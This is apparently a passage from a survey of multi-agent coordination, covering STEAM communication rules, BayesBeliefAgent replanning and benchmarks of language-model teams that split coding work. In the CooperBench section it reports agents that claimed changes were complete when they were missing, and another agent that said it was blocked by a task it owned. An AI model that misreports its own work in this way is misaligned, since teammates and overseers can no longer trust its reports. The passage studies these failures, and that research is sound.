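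STEAM explicitly represents team activities and how each member's role contributes to them. An activity may need all of its roles or just one of them, and one role may depend on another. For example, scouting a battle position needs both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them. If the only scout crashes, the others can infer that the activity has become impossible. They then look for a replacement with the necessary abilities and no other critical job, and if there is none, they fly home together. Joint plans in Bayesian Delegation lack these roles, but the designer of a STEAM team has to write them down in advance.

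A pilot that ends a team activity has to make sure that the others know, but radio messages take time and can give away the team's position. STEAM therefore sends a message only if

*uM* > *m*

where *u* is the probability that the others don't already know, *M* is the cost of a team out of step and *m* is the cost of the message. As with the threshold for joining a shared sub-task, the rule follows from comparing expected values. If ending the activity in step is worth *B*, sending the message yields *B* − *m* and keeping quiet yields *B* − *uM* on average.

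Suppose sending a message loses 5 points and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed something the pilot has seen. If it is a landmark on the route and missing it would lose 10 points, the expected loss is 1 point, so the pilot keeps quiet. If it is an enemy tank and missing it would lose 100 points, the expected loss is 10 points, so the pilot reports it.

A pilot may also be unsure whether the activity really has to end. If it has to end with probability *p*, and a false alarm costs *n*, the condition becomes

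*puM* > *m* + (1 − *p*)*n*

When false alarms are harmful and the pilot is very unsure, STEAM can send a weaker message that warns of a possible problem without calling off the activity.

Tambe compared a STEAM team, which followed this rule, with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that communicated only when the possible loss was large. With four helicopters, the STEAM and cautious teams completed their mission under all six conditions tested, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent one necessary message. In a transport mission, a reckless team did well with only one or two messages, but failed when a change of scenario made the transports arrive late.

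These results show that a team can leave out most messages if it chooses the right ones to send. How well the rule works elsewhere depends on *u*, *M* and *m*, which STEAM represents only as "low", "medium" or "high". The designer supplies the costs, and the program estimates *u* partly by assuming that teammates in the same place see the same things.

### Interrupting a plan when a partner surprises the agent

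An agent that cannot talk to its partner has to notice when a plan is out of date. Bayesian Delegation does this by planning again at every step, which takes a lot of computation. An agent that asks a language model for each plan has a similar problem, because each call takes time and money. BayesBeliefAgent, which Goel and colleagues presented in August 2026, is designed to replan only when it matters.

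A language model chooses a skill for the agent, such as chopping meat or washing a plate, which is much like a sub-task. An ordinary program then carries out the skill for up to 30 steps. Meanwhile, a separate Bayesian tracker estimates which skill the partner is using. Its prior favours skills the partner has already completed in the same episode. The tracker uses at most the last ten actions, so when the partner changes plan, old evidence cannot skew the estimate for long.

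The agent interrupts its own skill only if all of these conditions hold:

- Under its best estimate of the partner's skill, the partner's recent actions have a probability below 0.04.
- That estimate has stayed the same for at least three updates.
- The agent gives that estimate a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- It has not interrupted itself within the last six steps.

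For example, suppose the agent is chopping meat and has been confident for a while that its partner is cooking rice to go with it. If the partner starts chopping meat too, the agent stops and asks the language model for a new plan. If the agent had been unsure what the partner was doing, it would have carried on, since a surprising action means little when the agent was only guessing.

The agent checks for a contradiction before it updates its estimate. Otherwise the update would move the estimate to whichever skill best explains the new actions, and the agent would no longer detect the contradiction.

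The threshold of 0.04 can cause false alarms because the formula multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in the window, and the product shrinks even if the partner does nothing odd. Ten actions with a probability of 0.7 each have a product of 0.028, which would count as a contradiction. A threshold that adjusted for the number of actions would be safer, although the agent interrupted itself so rarely in the experiments that false alarms cannot have been common.

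### Correct beliefs and unsuitable actions

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a burrito-making version of the Overcooked kitchens, with 12 trained partners that each preferred certain jobs. They measured the belief-action gap, which is how often an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but then acts in a way that does not fit. The comparison agent, ProAgent, also plans with a language model but does not interrupt a skill when the partner changes course.

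| Measure | Agent | Open kitchen | Ring | Forced cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates of the partner's skill | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Belief-action gap | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| | ProAgent | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Both agents using the same skill | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| | ProAgent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

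In the open kitchen, the gap fell by half, although the agents' estimates of what their partners were doing hardly improved. Those estimates were already accurate, and the gap fell because the agents acted on them in time.

It is not quite clear which agent produced the comparison figures. A caption in the appendix attributes them to BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off, and the differences that Goel and colleagues report for that version match them exactly in all seven settings. If the caption is right, the two agents use the same tracker, so their equal accuracy is expected, and the comparison isolates the effect of interruption better than the main text suggests.

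The gap also depends on a manually written table of which jobs fit together. The table never lists doing the same job as the partner as a good fit, so the measure would count sensible help with a shared sub-task as a mistake. The table doesn't list passing an item as a good fit for any job either. The measure therefore suits teams that divide their work, but works poorly in kitchens where the cooks have to hand things over.

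Interrupting more often brought little benefit. These are the results in the open kitchen with partners that had preferences about plating and washing:

| When the agent replans | Reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts a confident estimate | 1,533 | 2 |
| On a ten-step schedule | 1,490 | 43 |
| When a second language model advises it | 1,480 | 119 |
| When the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |

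In six of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, at least one other rule earned more than BayesBeliefAgent's, but none did so consistently. The advantage of BayesBeliefAgent's rule is therefore that it gets similar results with far fewer calls to the language model. Its gain in reward over the version that never interrupts itself was statistically reliable in only two of seven settings, both in the open kitchen.

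Agents trained by reinforcement learning were stronger overall. At least one of the three kinds tested outscored BayesBeliefAgent in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the open kitchen with partners that had preferences about fetching ingredients, where BayesBeliefAgent scored 1,420 and the best trained agent scored 1,101.

In kitchens whose layout forced the cooks to cooperate, BayesBeliefAgent scored between 0 and 45, depending on the partners and the language model, while the trained agents averaged between 34 and 95. BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself less than once per episode. The agent on the ten-step schedule replanned about 80 times in the same kitchens and scored only 8 to 15, so better timing alone would not have helped. Goel and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the language model's weakness as a planner.

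## Language-model agents that divide work among themselves

Language-model agents that write code or documents together face the same decision as the cooks, but under different conditions. They can talk, although every message takes time to write and gives the others more to read. Outside experiments, they rarely start with a complete list of sub-tasks, so they have to work out what needs doing as well as who will do it. They also discover some dependencies only as they work. For example, one agent may rename a function while another is writing code that calls it by its old name. If each agent edits its own copy of the files, as programmers usually do, neither notices the problem until they merge their work.

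### Assigned work and self-chosen work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared teams that were assigned sub-tasks in advance by a program with teams that chose their own. Each team consisted of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) and had to write 20 short Python functions, each in its own file and with ready-made tests. Together, the functions made up a mathematics library, a data analysis or a set of drawing tools.

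The list of sub-tasks was therefore complete from the start, but the researchers varied how the sub-tasks depended on each other. In a chain, each function uses the one before it.

| Structure | Sub-tasks in a chain | Independent sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 |

The teams worked in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent saw which sub-tasks were finished and who had claimed the others, and then all the agents replied at once. In its reply, an agent could claim a sub-task, edit a file, run the tests or mark a sub-task as done.

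The median speedup was 1.36 for teams with assigned work and 0.88 for teams that chose their own work, so the typical team in the second group took about 14% longer than a single agent. Teams with assigned work gained most on the highly parallel structure and almost nothing on the highly serial one, as Amdahl's law predicts.

Teams that chose their own work also had a median of 19 test failures along the way, compared with 4 for assigned teams. Agents in the teams that chose their own work edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' files, and started on functions before the ones they depended on. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

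Self-choosing teams exchanged more messages, and the number grew with team size. They also had more idle rounds, in which an agent talked without finishing anything. One Claude agent reported 13 times in a row that it was blocked by an unfinished sub-task, though its message apparently listed the agent itself as the owner. In a Gemini run on a mixed structure, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. Towards the end, an agent with no work left said it would wait and encourage the others.

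All this talk used tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. For each run, Mieczkowski and colleagues expressed the team's token use as a multiple of a single agent's, then subtracted the team's speedup. A team that used three times the tokens for a speedup of two would have a difference of 1. The median difference was 0.02 for teams whose work was assigned and 1.17 for teams that chose their own. But on highly serial structures, even teams with assigned work used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speedup of 1.13.

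Self-choosing teams had an advantage when one agent was slow, because faster teammates could pick up any open task. The slowest agent in a round typically took 2.64 seconds longer than the average in assigned teams, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-choosing teams. Part of this difference probably comes from uneven workloads rather than slow agents, because the program gave a whole chain to one agent, which then had much more to write than the others. Consistent with this, the delay was longer on mixed structures (3.91 seconds) than on highly parallel ones (1.73 seconds).

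The comparison favours assigned work because the assigned teams had nothing to negotiate. The program divided the sub-tasks before the clock started, using a complete list of dependencies, and avoided hand-offs within a chain. A leader would have needed time to read the code and find the dependencies first. The experiment therefore shows how much a team could gain from a good division that somebody else has already worked out.

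The result for self-chosen work is probably too favourable, because the researchers excluded runs that reached the time limit and repeated them, and all 91 repeats were for self-choosing teams. However, the sub-tasks were tiny. An agent that needs a round of talk to claim a function it could write in one reply loses a large share of its time, and it would lose a smaller share if each sub-task took an hour.

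### Copies of one model that agree without negotiating

The three Gemini agents that claimed the same function faced Boutilier's problem of having several equally good plans. Agents can solve this problem by negotiating, but identical models may not always need to. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested teams of two to six simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. Each robot used its own copy of the same language model to rank the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once.

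If two robots wanted the same goal, each privately named the robot that should have it. For example, robot 1 might be three steps from the contested goal and five from its alternative, while robot 2 is four steps from the contested goal and eight from its alternative. The team would finish after five steps if robot 2 got the contested goal and after eight if robot 1 did, so both should name robot 2, even though it starts further from that goal. If the robots disagreed, they waited one step and tried again. After a second disagreement, the program picked a winner at random.

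The researchers tested seven models on 100 maps, with five trials per map. They also ran each trial using the same initial rankings but letting a fixed rule give every contested goal to the robot with the lowest number.

| Model | Agreement on the first try | Average steps with the fixed rule | Average steps with the model deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
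| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment takes 13.17 steps on average, so both Gemma models came close. The two Llama models did worse than a simple program that sends each robot to the nearest free goal, which took 16.11. (Two robots naming a winner at random would agree half the time, so Llama 3.1's 60.6% is not much of an achievement.)

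The teams finished faster because they agreed on a better winner, not just because they agreed. Robots following the fixed rule always agree, yet they took more steps with every model's rankings. Qwen's robots agreed more often than Phi-4's but finished later, because their initial rankings were poor and created more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma models'. The step counts exclude the time the models need to answer, so a fixed rule might still be faster in real time.

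Differences between the tasks help explain why copies of one model agreed here but clashed over Python functions. The robots saw the whole map and the length of every route, and were told in their prompts that the others were identical models. Each robot's goal was also independent of the others' goals, whereas a function in a chain has to work with the functions next to it.

The form of the question probably mattered too. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so they clash when each is asked which sub-task it should take itself but agree when each is asked who should take the goal. Bayesian Delegation likewise has every agent reason about the complete allocation instead of just its own part. A coding team could try this by having each agent name an owner for every open sub-task, although neither study tested that approach.

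### Sixteen agents and one bug

Even a team that never claims the same sub-task twice needs enough separate sub-tasks for all its agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes what happened when one team ran out of them. Carlini had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The team had no leader. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software that merged their files made the second choose again.

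This worked well at first, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. When it passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to getting different open-source programs to compile. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively a single enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

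Carlini solved this by changing the test. The new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel correctly. It compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents working on different files now found different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

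A different test produced a much better list of sub-tasks, so the agents could do more work in parallel even though the kernel had not changed. An estimate of parallelizability from a list of sub-tasks assumes that the list is the right one. A person, not the agents, found the new division. It was incomplete because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these pairs took a further technique.

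The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel, though on ordinary PC processors it needs GCC for one start-up component. Writing the compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost about $20,000 in model fees. Carlini did not run a single agent on the same project for comparison, so the speedup from using several agents is unknown.

### Separate parts that have to fit together

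Agents may divide the work cleanly and still produce parts that don't fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents add one feature each to the same program. They work on separate copies and know only their own assignment, but they can message each other at any time. Afterwards, the researchers merge the two sets of changes and test both features.

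Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had to add two features succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The design suggests that each extra agent brought an extra feature, which would lower the success rate because more features had to pass. But if each feature had the same independent chance of passing, the rate would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the extra features alone would not explain the whole decline.

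Exchanging messages made the agents less likely to edit the same lines, but had no significant effect on overall success. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the changes conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Edits to separate lines can still be incompatible. In one case, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

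Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly told the other what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change as complete when it was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions. The largest group resembles the belief-action gap that BayesBeliefAgent was designed to reduce, except that here the agent did not have to infer what its partner was doing.

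Letting the agents see each other's work is one possible solution, but it can create a different problem. In a May report using the newer GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) let agents fetch each other's changes during the task, and in 32% of pairs both agents submitted identical code that contained only one of the two features. In another arrangement, a lead agent combined the changes and resolved most of the conflicts, but 87% of that team's remaining failures came from combining the changes incorrectly or incompletely.

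Later results are much better. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 79.1% for a team of two equal agents, after excluding 183 tasks that they judged to be broken. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 25%, because the models and the set of tasks differ. On 47 tasks where the model was the same, the team completed 28 and a single agent 26. A lead of two tasks could easily be chance, but the large disadvantage of working as a pair reported in *CooperBench* had disappeared within the year.

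In Relic, an agent can propose a rule after several failures at the same point. For example, it can propose that changes to a shared interface need a review and up-to-date tests before anyone merges them. If the team adopts the rule, software enforces it. The rule belongs to the team, so an agent that replaces the reviewer also takes on the reviewer's duties. This makes up for a weakness of Boutilier's conventions, which help only if every partner already has them.

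Du and colleagues also gave rules from earlier projects to new teams with no memory of those projects. The new teams' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% when the teams had the rules as text to read, and 41.2% when software enforced them. Reading the rules therefore accounted for more of the gain than enforcing them did. In the main experiment, the system for making and enforcing rules raised average token use from 4.3 million to 7.3 million per run.

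### Sending the division of work as the message

Vague and forgotten promises are less of a problem if an agent has to state in its message exactly what both agents will do. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *GenCoord* to pairs of agents in the building game Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that the team has to deliver a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. A should hand over wooden planks if B is supposed to make the table, and the finished table otherwise.

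A's message lists the steps that A will carry out, such as delivering planks, and the steps that it wants B to carry out afterwards, such as making the table and putting it in a chest. B can accept the proposal, reject it or reply with an alternative, and A then revises its plan. When the two sets of steps fit together, they become a commitment.

Write C(*d*, *c*, *p*, *q*) for "*d* owes *c* the result *q* once *p* is true". A commitment then consists of two obligations:

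- C(A, B, ⊤, *H*): A owes B the hand-off *H*, without any condition (⊤ means "always true").
- C(B, A, *H*, *T*): B owes A the final result *T*, but only once the hand-off has taken place.

Once the program has checked B's inventory to confirm the hand-off, A's part is complete, even while B is still working. Wang and colleagues' cooks have no such way to tell when their own part is done.

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of writing the messages, using a small language model that they had trained for each one.

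| Form of message | Tasks completed | Tokens written | Median time to reach a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notation | 128 of 128 | 79 | 2.27 s |
| Same content in JSON, a longer standard format | 128 of 128 | 268 | 7.07 s |
| Free-form language | 128 of 128 | 266 | 7.13 s |

The short notation cut the time by 68.2% compared with free-form language. JSON messages with the same structure and content took almost as long as free-form language, so the agents saved time by writing less rather than by structuring their messages. The median time for a whole task fell by only 17%, because the agents spent most of it moving and building. With a larger hosted model from DeepSeek, agents completed nearly every task using either free-form language or the short notation, and the notation reduced the average time to a commitment by 30%.

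Longer commitments also helped. On kinds of task the small model had not practised, agents that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time. They also made fewer decisions per task, about two instead of three. This seems to contradict Bayesian Delegation, in which an agent chooses again after every move, but the experiment did not measure the cost of changing a long commitment partway through, because nothing unexpected happened in these Minecraft worlds.

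An agreement can also be clear but wrong. In tests where the model had to interpret a written task description, 2,198 runs failed after the agents had reached a commitment. In 2,181 of these, the agents did exactly what they had agreed to do, but it was the wrong job. When the researchers replaced B's reply with an incorrect one, the agents kept all 403 commitments they made but completed none of the 480 tasks. The method has so far coordinated only pairs of agents with a shared set of skills and reliable messages, and each kind of task had only two possible divisions of work.

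### Local work with a check on the whole

Another way to catch bad combinations is to test them before accepting them. In Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, each agent owns one part of a shared solution, and a program evaluates the whole. This is not a fully decentralised team, since the researchers assign the parts and the program decides which changes to accept. The agents search for improvements independently:

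1. Each agent looks for a better version of its own part while the other parts stay fixed.
2. It takes into account a correction, which describes how its changes would affect the other parts.
3. The program scores each proposal as part of the complete solution.
4. It accepts one proposal, or a combination that it has checked, and the next round begins.

In the main test, nine robots had to cross a grid without colliding. Three agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B each planned routes for three of the robots. The correction gave an agent information about known collisions with the other agents' robots.

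The team found collision-free plans in all 40 runs, but in only 2 of 20 without the correction. In most of those 20 runs, each agent had found the best routes for its own three robots, so none had reason to change them and the collisions remained. The final check could reject a bad change, but it gave the agents no information about what to try instead.

The team was only slightly more reliable than a single agent planning for all nine robots, which found a collision-free plan in 39 of 40 runs. The team's routes were shorter on average, but the evidence was clear on only one of the two maps. With nine robots, the team was not reliably faster. With 18 robots on two separate floors, six agents had a median search time of 595 seconds, compared with 1,200 for a single agent. The researchers assembled the six-agent results by pairing earlier runs of three-agent teams, which is reasonable because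 robots on different floors never meet. Accepting the best combination of proposals, instead of one proposal per floor in each round, shortened the search by about another 30%.

Ilin and Richtárik also proved how quickly such a team must improve. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the starting solution and the best possible one. After *K* rounds, the expected difference is at most

(1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + (*B*/α)(1 − (1 − α)ᴷ), with α = μ*q*/κ

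Here μ measures how much of the remaining difference agents could remove by changing one part at a time, and *q* is the share of those improvements that they find. κ is the number of groups when the parts are divided so that no two in the same group can affect each other, and *B* comes from errors in the corrections. If the corrections are exact, *B* is zero and the difference shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the guarantee stops improving at *B*/α, however long the agents search.

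On one map, μ was 0.43 and *q* was about 0.66. Any two agents' robots might collide, so κ = 3, and exact corrections are guaranteed to close about 9% of the remaining difference each round. The proposals usually combined much better than in this worst case, as if κ were about 1.2, which would raise the figure to 24%.

The guarantee requires that some agent can always improve the solution by changing only its own part. This fails if two modules share an interface that can change only when both modules change at once. Each agent sees that its own change would break the program, so neither proposes one. Changing the interface is a sub-task that requires cooperation, and the two agents would need a joint plan. This protocol cannot produce one, because every agent assumes during its search that the other parts stay as they are. Six of the final routing plans in the audited runs were stuck in this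 way, although all were already close to the best possible.

### When a team does better than one agent

If a single agent can do the whole job, dividing the work may not be worthwhile. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program combined their results. In the others, they talked directly to each other, communicated through a coordinator, or did both. Every arrangement had the same total amount of computation.

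Teams performed between 80.8% better and 70.0% worse than a single agent. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where a coordinator could give agents separate questions to investigate. The largest loss was in a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, and every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents talked directly to each other had a 9.2% advantage in searching the web, which offers many separate places to look.

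Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a coordinator amplified them only 4.4-fold, because the coordinator could catch some errors before they reached the final answer.

A formula based on these measurements picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. It is therefore better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well they will do. Teams and single agents had the same computation budget, so a team of four had to share what a single agent could use alone. This is a fair test for anyone paying by the token, but someone who needs a quick result might be willing to pay for more computation, and the comparison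 measured success rather than time saved.

There are many possible arrangements between a coordinator that decides everything and agents that decide for themselves. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested 15 settings of a number *d* that runs from 0 to 1. At *d* = 0, the whole question goes to a centrally controlled group, and at *d* = 1 it goes to a self-organising group, whose members choose whether to answer it, split it or pass it on. At values in between, a coordinator divides the question into pieces and sends each piece to one of the two groups. Up to *d* = 0.5, the pieces are small and each goes to the self-organising group with probability 2*d*. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the probability is 2*d* − 1.

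An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six cases. (The second MMLU-Pro row is for agents that had practised on similar questions.)

| Test | Central control only | Best intermediate setting | Pieces sent to the self-organising group | Self-organising only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% | 99.98% | 95.3% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 66.7% | 20% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2% | 85.6% | 100% | 84.1% |
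| MMLU-Pro, after practice | 70.5% | 84.8% | 50% or 0.02% (tied) | 64.3% |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 73.0% | 0.02% | 55.4% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 0.02% | 4.2% |

The fourth column weakens the apparent case for mixing the two kinds of control. In three of the five successes, nearly all the pieces went to the same group, and in a fourth, such a setting tied for first place. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may not have caused the gains. Dividing the question into pieces first is a more likely explanation. The comparison also favours the intermediate settings over the two extremes, because it uses the best of 13 intermediate settings, with only two or three runs of each.

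The effect of adding agents to a team depends heavily on the model they use. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for agents in simulated environments, average success across models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The small model InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall success rate, at 84.8%. Communication generally helped agents that made their own decisions, but it only partly made up for the lack of a central planner with access to every agent's information.

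Chirra and colleagues extended their kitchen experiments to two card games and again found that the results depended on the model. Only programs written by the most capable models coordinated better than earlier methods, and not in every game. In Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, specially trained agents still scored higher with partners of their own kind, but the models' programs scored higher with an unfamiliar bot.
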